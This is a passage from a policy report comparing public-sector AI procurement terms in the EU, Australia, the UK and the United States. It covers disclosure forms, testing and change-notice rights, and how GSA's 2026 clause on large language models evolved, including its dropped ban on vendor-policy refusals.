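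Defenders reply that buyers were always meant to adapt the clauses. The Public Buyers Community told buyers in 2023 to customise them for each purchase. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, treats them as a library from which buyers pick the terms that fit their risks. A buyer of a tool that drafts marketing copy may not need even the light set, while a buyer of a low-risk forecasting system might borrow the conformity check from the high-risk set. Wall adds that vendors can use the clauses to work out what they can honestly promise.

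As the defenders say, no single accuracy figure could suit both housing benefit and tram timetables, but that does not explain the lack of examples for common purchases. A sample annex for benefit systems, with separate error limits for different groups of applicants, would give a small city a starting point that the vendor had not written. Sanchez-Graells's claim that "nothing has really changed" since 2023 slightly overstates the case, because quality management and explanations have a new status, but the annexes he criticises stayed almost as empty as before.

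SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a template by private-sector lawyers from the Society for Computers and Law, deals with models more directly than the EU's clauses do. It has headings for general-purpose AI, serious incidents, and what happens when regulators reclassify a model as posing systemic risk. The EU's high-risk set has no article on any of these. Sanchez-Graells notes that the society's clauses also require a return to an earlier version when the AI malfunctions. That would help the benefits office after a bad model update, if the developer still offered the old model.

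### Little evidence of use

There appears to be no public count of contracts that contain the EU clauses. The community asks authorities to report their use to Public Sector Tech Watch, a Commission database. Inside Privacy noted in 2025 that the database held more than 900 examples of public bodies using AI, but these do not show how many of the bodies used the clauses to buy it. *MCC-AI-Light* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database on the light version of the clauses, does not report any purchases.

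Claims of wider influence also have little support. Wall writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming" a reliable source of best practice for private contracts, and repeats the claim in the Oregon State Bar's guide, calling them "battle-tested". Neither piece names a company that signed the clauses or a dispute that tested them. The law firms quoted in the guide mostly say that private buyers could use the clauses.

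On the four-step test, the clauses give a buyer a detailed way to ask for safety. How often vendors agree is unknown, and nothing in the text extends a vendor's commitments to the model developer. No public evidence links the clauses to a change in how any developer tests or releases its models. The developer's duties to its business customers under Article 53 come from legislation and do not depend on the clauses.

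## Shared clauses for public buyers in Australia, the United Kingdom and American cities

Public buyers in Australia, the UK and the United States cannot rely on the EU's AI Act, so what they get from a vendor depends more on the contract. Many are also too small to bargain alone. A town that spends a few thousand dollars a year on a chatbot rarely has a lawyer who specialises in AI, and the vendor can easily do without its business. Such buyers share terms in the hope that vendors will find it harder to refuse a request that hundreds of customers make in the same words.

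### Australia's clauses on vendors' use of AI

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the Australian government on buying technology, published AI model clauses on 17 March 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* identifies them as version 2.0. Lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS) helped develop the clauses, and the AGS briefing *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) describes two main uses. The clauses can apply when a vendor uses AI while delivering something else, such as a consultant preparing a report with a chatbot, or when a vendor builds an AI system for the agency. They are not a complete contract, and agencies pick the ones that fit their purchase.

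The consultant would need the agency's written approval before using an AI system for the work. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, points out that this covers even background research, so an agency that insists on approving every use could delay a large project. The consultant would also have to check that the AI's output is accurate and reliable. Mallesons doubts that a supplier can guarantee accuracy and reliability, but thinks it can at least check the work it hands over.

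The consultant must keep records of which AI systems it used, how it used them, what data they handled and which other systems they interacted with. The agency can ask for these records only while the consultant is still using AI to deliver the service. If someone finds a mistake in the consultant's report a year later, the agency may have no right to see the records unless it has extended the clause.

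The ban on certain products extends further up the supply chain than the other clauses. The vendor must keep banned AI out of its own work and the work of its direct and indirect suppliers. Australian agencies already have to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, and Kaspersky, a Russian security company. A vendor can comply by switching to another developer's model, so DeepSeek can lose customers without being required to make its models safer.

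The clauses also restrict how vendors use an agency's data. AGS explains that a vendor may not mine the data or feed it into a language model unless the contract allows it. An agency that buys a chatbot has to make an exception, because the chatbot cannot answer a question without sending it to a model. The exception could let the vendor use the data to answer questions but not to train models.

### Approving the underlying model

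Later in 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) released a full contract that builds on the model clauses, according to techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*. The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* covers off-the-shelf and custom AI products that run online. Unlike the EU's clauses, it lets the buyer control which underlying model the vendor uses. The vendor may use only a model that the specification names or the buyer has approved in writing. The model must also meet the buyer's requirements on its country of origin, its ownership, and where it stores and processes data.

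The vendor needs new approval for any change that would break those requirements. It might need approval if the developer moved its data processing from Sydney to Singapore, but might not need it for an update that made the model more willing to give dangerous medical advice, as long as the model's owner and servers stayed the same. An agency can reduce this gap by naming the exact version of the model or adding requirements for its behaviour. Even then, the agency can only refuse the new version and end the contract, because the vendor cannot make the developer keep the old one running.

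The approval clause for off-the-shelf products also contains a drafting error. It refers to requests under two clauses from the set for customised systems, which buyers are supposed to delete if they use only the off-the-shelf set. An agency therefore has to correct the references before it can rely on the clause with confidence.

Several other terms deal directly with what the AI does:

- **Incident notice.** The vendor must notify the agency immediately if it knows of or suspects an AI incident or hazard. Agencies can extend this to harmful output and to behaviour that nobody intended or predicted.
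- **Circuit breaker.** The vendor must be able to stop the system immediately when the agency asks, and the agency must have a control of its own for doing so.
- **Harm.** The vendor must ensure that the system "does not cause harm to any person", except to the extent that the agency contributes to the breach.
- **Training data.** The vendor must look for bias, reduce it as far as reasonably possible, and ensure that the use of the data infringes nobody's rights.
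- **Testing.** The vendor must test for output that could harm or discriminate against people. The agency may run its own tests, and an optional clause lets it leave the contract after a trial.

A vendor that rents its model can provide the circuit breaker without the developer's help by cutting the connection between its product and the model. It can also meet the incident duty, but only for incidents it knows about, and the large developers' standard terms do not require them to tell the vendor when a model develops problems. The promises about harm and training data are much riskier, because a small software firm would be guaranteeing the behaviour of a model it does not control and the legality of data it has never seen.

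The template also sets the order of precedence between the agency's terms and the vendor's. If a vendor requires an official to click "I agree" to its online terms, those terms have no effect.

Agencies do not have to use any of this wording, but they must follow the government's AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced that a new version of the policy, in force since 15 December 2025, would require an impact assessment for AI use cases. *Appendix A* of the government's AI plan set a target of requiring suppliers on two government-wide panels to declare any planned use of AI by the end of 2025. The government planned to add AI clauses to the standard Commonwealth contracts in early 2026.

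*Appendix 3*, Australian guidance on buying small trial projects, recommends that agencies make vendors document a model's logic and limitations, but warns that vendors "may push back" by citing their intellectual property. The DTA has more leverage when it negotiates for the whole government. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens sovereignty requirements for major technology contracts* reports that the DTA will judge major suppliers in such deals on protection from foreign legal control, cyber risks and vendor lock-in. These criteria concern the security and independence of government systems more than the behaviour of a model.

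### The UK's disclosure questions

The UK government's main instruction on this subject is a procurement policy note, *PPN 017* (2025), which applies to central government departments, their executive agencies and other national public bodies. It does not cover city councils, although Procurement Pathway's *PPN 017 (PA 2023)* adds that other public buyers "may wish to apply" the same approach. Whittaker's *Improving Transparency of AI Use in Public Procurement* notes that the February 2025 text did not change the policy set out in the previous version.

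Departments must take account of the policy note, but they can choose whether to ask bidders about AI. They can ask whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether it will use AI to deliver the contract. The second question matters more for safety, because the answer could lead a department to investigate further or change the contract. The note itself places no duty on bidders. A bidder has to answer a question only if the department includes it in the tender documents, and has to keep a promise only if it is written into the contract.

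In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the earlier version for concentrating on the risk that AI-written bids contain invented facts. Invented facts are a problem for the official who marks the bids, but a bid free of errors can still offer an unsafe product.

When buying AI itself, departments can consult the government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement*. These are also advice, aimed at central departments but open to other public bodies. They encourage buyers to avoid systems that nobody can explain and not to become dependent on one vendor. Each department has to turn that advice into contract terms, which is the "regulation by contract" that Sanchez-Graells objects to.

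### The GovAI Coalition and its templates

American cities began sharing terms because vendors were reluctant to answer their questions. Companies hesitated when San José asked about privacy and the use of data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The city's privacy staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. The group published its first templates on 13 March 2024. By then it had more than 150 local, county and state agencies, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by a San José employee. It has since grown to more than 600 public bodies, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

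The coalition's best-known template is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. Completed forms go into a registry that other governments can search. A vendor has to submit one to join the coalition, but each government decides whether to require it for a purchase.

Suppose a small firm sells cities a chatbot that answers residents' questions about building permits, and rents the model from a large developer. The table lists the main fields, drawn from the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* and the two studies discussed below.

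| Field | What the firm can truthfully write |
|---|---|
| Vendor, system name and overview | A full answer, including which model it rents |
| Purpose, options and default settings | A full answer about its own product |
| Intended domain | A full answer, once it has checked the developer's usage policy |
| Training data | The permit documents it added, and whatever the developer has published about the rest |
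| Testing conditions | Its own tests, with the date and the model version |
| Performance metrics | How often the chatbot answered a set of permit questions correctly |
| Bias | Results for its own product, such as error rates in English and Spanish |
| Robustness and poor operating conditions | Weaknesses it has found, but no assurance that the next model will share them |
| Explainability | Which permit document an answer came from, but not how the model chose its words |
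| Updates | Its own schedule, and whatever notice the developer promises |
| Independent evaluations | Outside tests of the chatbot, listed separately from outside tests of the model |
| Responsible-AI strategy | Its own policies, with a link to the developer's |

The firm can answer most of the FactSheet well if it tests its product. The main exception is the training of the rented model, where the firm can only repeat or link to the developer's statements. The form does not require the developer to check or sign the answers, so a completed FactSheet is not evidence that the developer has accepted a duty.

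The coalition's vendor agreement turns some requests into duties. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an addendum that a city can attach to its contract. The vendor has to prepare a plan for AI incidents, remedy them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the AI's performance. The permit-chatbot firm could do most of this alone. It could, for instance, withdraw a wrong answer about fire exits and add a filter, but it could not retrain the model that produced the answer.

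Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied picked the template items that mattered most to them and did not plan to use the templates unchanged. This makes sense for each city, but it weakens the case for sharing templates. A vendor that receives twenty different versions of the agreement has to negotiate twenty times and has less reason to adopt one standard answer or pass one standard request to its developer.

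### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors submitted to the coalition by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two reviewers scored each form from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed. Vendors did best at explaining their products' purpose and limits, for which 16 forms got the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

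Performance results were just as scarce. Twenty-one FactSheets gave none, though 18 of those named or alluded to a measure. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a city could not easily compare their products. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little unless the city knows what the questions were.

Vendors that build on models such as GPT-4 said they could not disclose information they did not have. This explains many of the gaps on training data, which some interviewees suggested filling with standard entries for the most common models. It does not explain the missing performance results, because a vendor can test its own chatbot without knowing how the developer trained the model. Those results are probably missing more because vendors worried that competitors would read their answers, either in the registry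 or through public-records requests, and because many saw the form as a chance to advertise.

Some officials did not want technical detail. One told the researchers that what mattered was how the product solved the problem. The coalition's review mostly checks whether a form is complete, not whether its answers are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone. They see the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation, to be followed by independent audits, trials and exchanges between governments that have used the same product. A city could ask a vendor that relies on "mandatory human review" to control bias who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the AI. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which gave them good access but may have made them more hopeful about the form.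 The scores are harder to dispute, although they measure only how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true.

### Purchases that never reach the procurement office

A FactSheet or vendor agreement is useful only if someone sends it to the vendor before the purchase. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and compared their accounts with the cities' purchasing documents. All seven cities used AI from vendors, and five could not develop their own.

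In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract. The interviewees described several ways around this process. Employees can often buy a cheap subscription with a government payment card, because purchases below a set price don't require competitive bids. They can also use a free tool or accept a donated one. A city may "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without renegotiating the terms.

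One procurement director explained that the price limits exist to direct attention to the riskiest purchases. Price indicates risk reasonably well for office furniture, but poorly for AI tools. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. The city normally accepts the vendor's standard terms for such tools, so nobody makes a request for safety and the first step of the four-step test is not met.

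Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal procurement process. Their interviews cannot establish what share, since nobody counted purchases. The sample is also weighted towards large cities because the team recruited through professional contacts. Smaller cities probably have fewer staff to catch informal purchases, so the problem may be worse there.

As a remedy, one city sent anything involving an outside company, including donations, through a central review. Three cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and low-cost tools as well as formal purchases. These reviews depend on employees reporting what they want to use, unless the city builds the check into a purchasing system that everyone has to use.

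### Refusals, concessions and cities that walked away

The same interviews are some of the best evidence of how vendors respond when a city does ask. Many vendors refused to complete a FactSheet or answer AI questions in a tender, often citing intellectual property. Cities could not find out whether training data contained copyrighted work, whether the vendor would train on the city's data, or how accurate a product was for different groups. Some vendors would not change their contracts or make the safety changes a city had requested. Others would not let existing customers opt out of new AI features.

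The outcome depended largely on who had authority inside the city. One city required approval from its AI reviewers, and the official in charge rejected a product after the vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Another city stopped paying for Zoom over concerns about its AI notetaker, but several cities struggled to turn off AI features in office software they could not do without.

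Some vendors cooperated. One supplier of autonomous drones disclosed the environments where its technology was inaccurate, and the city made the drones safer to use by changing its own rules to keep them out of those environments. Another city got no performance results from the vendor of its gunshot-detection system and had to create its own measures.

Cities also had trouble judging the answers they received. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for statistical measures of accuracy but did not know which values were good enough. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give made-up answers. Shared questions help cities raise such risks more than they help them judge the answers, because the coalition's templates leave each government to decide how much risk it will accept.

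None of these accounts describes a model developer changing its training, testing or release plans because a city asked. Most of the refusals came from the vendor, at the second step of the test, so those requests probably never reached a developer.

### State rules that make disclosure a condition of sale

States buy more than cities do and can write purchasing rules that their agencies must follow. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to adopt standard AI clauses, review riskier purchases more closely, and make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. It warns that some contracts last a decade or more, so a state that leaves these terms out may wait years to add them. Making the fact sheets compulsory would address refusals to complete them, but not vague answers or vendors' inability to inspect models they rent from other companies.

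California already requires bidders to disclose generative AI in their products, including AI from subcontractors, and to complete a state fact sheet about it. The state can disqualify a bidder that hides its use of AI. After reading the fact sheet, it can also add special terms to the contract or reject a bid as too risky. A voluntary FactSheet carries no such consequences.

In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to recommend new vendor certifications, in which companies would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order did not itself set a new condition for winning a contract. Under such a certification, a developer selling directly to the state would attest to its own safeguards. But if the certification covers only the company that signs the contract, a reseller could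 attest to its own policies without any attestation from the model's developer.

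## The US federal government, from White House memos to a binding clause

Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, has had a mandatory clause for buying large language models. The clause lets agencies run their own tests on a model and requires vendors to report when the model's safeguards weaken. GSA wrote it after three memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. The memos bind agencies, so a vendor has no duty under them until an agency writes one into a contract.

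### Three memos in fifteen months

The Biden administration issued the first procurement memo, M-24-18, in September 2024. If AI could affect people's rights or safety, an earlier memo already required agencies to test it in realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated and keep monitoring it. Agencies that buy their AI need the vendor's help to do this, so M-24-18 told them to obtain documentation from vendors and to provide for testing and monitoring in the contract. For generative AI, it also encouraged them to ask how the vendor had trained and evaluated the model, including any red teaming.

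M-24-18 had little time to affect any contract. It covered tenders issued from 23 March 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-22 on 3 April.

M-25-22 kept much of the old memo. Agencies still had to monitor the AI they bought, and a companion memo still required testing and an impact assessment before they used "high-impact" AI. Vendors still could not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. However, M-25-22 dropped the separate guidance on generative AI and added a preference for American products. An agency buying a tool to screen benefit claims could still demand tests of it, but the memo no longer prompted the agency to ask how the developer had red-teamed the underlying model.

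The third memo, M-26-04, was mainly about political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that limits agencies to language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should not favour "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. The memo, issued in December 2025, told agencies which documents to request from vendors as evidence of compliance. It set a minimum list for every purchase of a language model and an enhanced list for when an agency needs to know more.

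| What the agency requests | List | Do large developers already publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | Minimum | Yes |
| Model, system or data card | Minimum | Yes, for most major models |
| Guides for users | Minimum | Yes |
| A way to report output that breaks the principles | Minimum | General feedback tools, seldom one for this purpose |
| Training choices and standing instructions that affect the answers | Enhanced | In part |
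| Bias tests, with methods and results | Enhanced | In part |
| Settings that the agency can control | Enhanced | Mostly, in product manuals |
| Changes that other companies made to the model | Enhanced | No, because the developer may not know of them |

A large developer could meet most of the minimum list by sending links. The enhanced list requires more. Its last item is useful for safety as well as neutrality, because a reseller that adds its own instructions to a rented model can undo some of the developer's safeguards, and the developer's system card would not cover that change. Neither list requires tests for dangerous capabilities, although the system card may include some.

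### The March draft barred refusals

GSA published the first draft of its clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that GSA negotiates in advance and other agencies order from. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an agency could use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and the AI "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the discretionary policies of the vendor or its suppliers.

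The effect of that ban depends on how a developer restricts its model. A developer can train the model to decline certain requests, put a separate filter in front of it, give it standing instructions, or forbid a use in its usage policy. The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Refusals learned in training would have remained, but the ban would have overridden filters, instructions and usage policies.

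Suppose a government scientist working on a vaccine asks a model how a pathogen spreads, and a filter blocks the question. Under the draft, the vendor would have had to lift the filter because the scientist's work is lawful. There is a reasonable case for this, since the government does defensive research and may not want a private company deciding which lawful questions its scientists can ask. But the filter also protects the public if someone steals the scientist's password, a case the draft did not provide for.

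The same draft required the vendor to tell the agency within seven days of identifying a change that weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". A vendor that removed a filter to comply with the ban on refusals might have had to report the removal. The two terms make sense together only if GSA wanted agencies, not vendors, to decide which safeguards to keep.

The law firm Baker Botts saw a conflict between the ban and the truthfulness principle, because developers often make a model refuse on topics where its answers are unreliable. The conflict is real but manageable, because a model can answer and add a warning. The firm also argued that the draft would forbid safeguards that the EU's AI Act requires. This is less convincing, because a legally required safeguard is hardly "discretionary". The firm linked the ban to the Defense Department's demand that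 Anthropic accept any lawful use of its models.

Baker Botts made a stronger argument about small vendors. It described a 200-person company that sells document-analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses a developer's model under a click-through agreement. The draft made the company responsible for the developer's compliance, which the company had no practical way to check. M-26-04 had declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". That wording could expose a vendor to claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against companies that knowingly bill the government on false terms. Whistleblowers can bring such cases themselves, and filed 1,297 in the 2025 fiscal year. OMB's wording does not settle whether a breach is material, though, because the Supreme Court has held that a court must consider whether the breach would actually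 have affected payment.

GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments. On 19 March, a day before the deadline, it extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from the next update to the Schedule, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

### From the drafts to the text in force

GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the draft as a way to gather feedback before taking further action. GSA held a public session in July and accepted comments until 3 August. At the end of September, it issued the final text as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own purchasing regulations that can apply before formal rulemaking. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that carries these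 deviations, lets purchasing staff use new wording immediately.

The table draws on the March text and on four accounts of the later versions. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) cover the June version. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), a report for the news site FedScoop, are the main accounts of the text in force.

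| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and refusals | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Only the purposes in the contract, and no ban on refusals | No reported change from June |
| Order of precedence | Clause overrides the terms of the vendor and its suppliers | Clause overrides the vendor's terms and commercial agreements | Same, including terms that users accept by clicking |
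| Flow-down | Vendor answers for every AI supplier | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier, including model developers | Suppliers that work on the AI and handle government data |
| Incident notice | 72 hours for security incidents, then daily updates | Same | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
| Change notice | Seven days after identifying weaker safeguards | Same, or as soon as practicable for unplanned changes | Seven days after identifying weaker safeguards |
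| Government testing | At any time, with tests the vendor may never see | Same, but the agency must explain a finding of bias that it acts on | Right to test kept |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Liability for the cost of removing the AI | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped by the official in charge, after written notice and a chance to fix the fault | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

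The ban on refusals lasted about three months. Without it, a developer's filters and usage policy can still apply when an agency uses the model, unless they conflict with another part of the clause.

Because the clause takes precedence, a vendor cannot use its online terms to avoid the notice duties. But the clause does not change the vendor's separate contract with the developer, so the vendor may owe the agency something the developer never promised to supply.

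GSA also changed which purchases the clause covers. The June draft excluded models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The final text expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools if the AI is a material feature and handles government data, so it covers some of the AI features that buyers otherwise acquire without a review. The clause normally doesn't cover a consultant who uses a chatbot only on its own systems, whereas Australia's clauses would require the agency's approval for that use.

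### What an agency can find out about a changed model

OpenAI's standard agreement promises an email if OpenAI reduces functionality, but loosening a filter on medical questions would probably not count. The GSA clause could require notice of that change, because vendors must report material changes that weaken "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increase bias or make answers less truthful.

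According to the software writer Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the vendor's notice must describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and what harm the evaluation found. A one-line announcement that the model has "improved" would not be enough.

Zava points out a weakness in the duty's timing. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the agency may not hear about it until its staff have used the weaker model for weeks. A vendor that rents its model and never tests it may never identify the change, and so have nothing to report, unless the developer announces it.

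The government's right to run its own tests partly makes up for this. An agency can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It can test the product as its own staff use it, including any instructions or filters the vendor has added. The vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools.

For example, an agency could test its chatbot every week with 500 questions it should refuse, such as requests for a lethal dose of a common medicine. If the refusal rate fell from 98% to 90%, the agency would know something had changed, even if the vendor had not noticed. It could then suspend the chatbot without first proving a breach, because the final text allows suspension "at any time".

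The clause does not limit such tests to everyday risks, so an agency with the right specialists could check whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, even though the clause names neither. No other contract terms described so far give the buyer such a broad and explicit right to test a model's behaviour. However, the clause does not require agencies to use this right, and an agency without test questions will learn nothing from it.

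The March draft let GSA keep its tests secret and treated them as government data, which vendors may not use for training. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test, but it also makes a mistaken result harder to dispute, which was one of Baker Botts's complaints. In June GSA agreed to disclose enough for a vendor to understand a finding of bias and fix the problem. Crowell & Moring counted this among the main gains for vendors.

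When a vendor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one while the old one still works. The minimum is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft had the same periods and the same "reasonable efforts" qualification. Zava warns that an evaluation window is of little use to an agency without its own test suite.

Agencies also get a record of the steps an AI system took to reach an answer. The March draft required a summary of the intermediate steps, such as which sources the system consulted and which model handled the request. Under the final text, as Zava describes it, the vendor must summarise only the steps that the system performs and records, and the summary is expressly "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This narrower requirement is more honest, since a model's account of its own reasoning can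 be wrong. An agency can still use the record to find out that an AI agent opened a file it had no reason to read.

### A retirement notice reaches the agency

How much of this still holds through a chain of suppliers depends on the model developer's timetable. Zava provides a recent example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement.

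Suppose a small firm uses the older model in a tool that summarises public comments for a federal agency, under a contract that already contains the GSA clause. Because Anthropic controls the retirement, the firm has five business days from receiving Anthropic's notice to tell the agency, and must make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available.

If the firm uses all five days, the agency hears on 7 October, with 54 days left. To have 30 days for testing, the agency needs access to the new model by 31 October. That gives the firm a little over three weeks after its notice to connect the new model to its product and check that the summaries still work. If the firm takes until 16 November, the agency has only two weeks to test. The firm may still not have broken the contract, because it promised only its best efforts.

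If the agency finds that the new model omits comments objecting to the proposed rule, it can refuse the replacement, suspend the tool or ask the firm to try another developer's model. But it cannot keep using the old model after 30 November, because neither the agency nor the firm controls Anthropic's servers.

If the firm rented the model through a cloud company that took a week to forward the notice, the firm's five days would start a week later, leaving less time. The clause makes the vendor pass on a warning quickly, but the developer decides how much warning to give, and Anthropic's standard commercial terms do not promise the 61 days it gave here. With 20 days' notice, a 30-day trial alongside the old model would be impossible.

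### Who should answer for a rented model

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them about duties that a vendor cannot perform alone. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes how two of the commenting companies, at opposite ends of the supply chain, see the problem.

Palantir, whose customers run other companies' models on its platform, called it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform provider should answer for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

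Nvidia, which publishes models as well as making chips, warned that the flow-down rules would shut open-weight models out of federal work. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so its publisher may never deal with the government or see its data. The publisher would then have no contract in which to accept the duties meant for model developers.

Nvidia also pointed to a July letter from more than 230 companies, including Palantir, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is a fair reason for outside inspection, but it does not show that open-weight models are safer, because a publisher cannot withdraw a downloaded model when someone finds a dangerous fault.

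Trade groups focused on vendors that rely on other companies' models. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), vendors say they cannot guarantee that a rented model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reading prompts, or force the model to reveal intermediate steps. Placing the clause above all commercial terms would make vendors liable without giving them those powers. The coalition asked for protection when a developer refuses to cooperate, and for a duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of a guarantee.

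BSA, which represents software companies, complained that vendors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

These groups speak for companies that would bear the cost, but their description of the supply chain matches what vendors told American cities. The agency has a contract only with the vendor, so if the groups' remedy excuses the vendor whenever the developer refuses, nobody owes the agency anything for the model's behaviour. Full liability, as under the GDPR, gives a vendor a reason to choose suppliers that accept the same duties, and adopting Palantir's argument would remove that incentive. The argument is more persuasive for a small firm with a click-through agreement than for a large platform that can choose between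 several developers and bargain with each.

GSA made some concessions to vendors. The vendor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it need only make best efforts when choosing and overseeing suppliers. It can show compliance through flow-down terms, written statements from suppliers and records of its checks. GSA also dropped the four supplier roles. A supplier now has to accept the clause only if it works on the AI and handles government data, which is close to Nvidia's proposal that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

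That change largely determines when the clause reaches a model developer:

- If the developer sells directly to the agency, it is the vendor, and the whole clause binds it.
- If a vendor sends the agency's prompts to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and has to accept the relevant terms.
- If a cloud company runs the model and the developer never receives the prompts, the clause may stop at the cloud company.
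- If the vendor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the publisher will normally have no duties.

Basing obligations on who receives the data makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives a file cannot leak it. It works less well for safety, because the developer trained the model and knows most about its faults, even if it never sees a government prompt. In the last two cases, the vendor still has to report weaker safeguards, but it has to find them itself or rely on what the developer publishes.

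The final text also exempts fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from the requirement to pass on the rules about foreign control. It does not exempt open-weight models. In August, White House officials said the government's security reviews would cover only closed models for now, according to Will. An agency that uses an open-weight model may therefore have to do most of the safety testing itself.

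### "Unbiased AI" and the government's own data

The neutrality requirement became stricter before it was weakened. In March a vendor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its AI followed the unbiased AI principles, but in June the vendor had to "ensure" that it did. Jenner & Block advised vendors to discuss content moderation with their AI suppliers and to record cases in which a model declined a government request. The advice reflects the risk that an official who dislikes a refusal could describe a safety rule as a political one.

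The final clause drops most of this wording. A vendor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah". She thought it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the executive order still binds agencies, and vendors must still supply documents about the principles on request.

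Civil-liberties groups had objected to the principles in a joint letter. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the reduced version would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", but thought officials could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias, but was concerned that the government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said people could understand very differently.

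That vagueness affects the whole testing right, because an agency can use the same power to check whether a chatbot gives lethal medical advice and whether its account of climate change suits the administration. Suspension "at any time" applies in both cases. Publishing a definition of the safety tests would reduce the risk of abuse but make the tests easier to prepare for.

Tillipman had more direct influence on the data rules. The drafts barred vendors from using government data to train or improve their models, but exempted technical information such as processing times. The exemption was hard to define because a record of how many questions an agency asked about one company could reveal an investigation, even if it contained none of the questions. At GSA's July session, Tillipman suggested protecting information that exists because the government used the AI and that shows, alone or combined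 with other records, how the government works. GSA adopted a definition close to hers.

Other commenters asked GSA to exclude system-generated logs and metadata from the data it would own, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final text excludes more technical information than the drafts did, and it also excludes the vendor's own background material.

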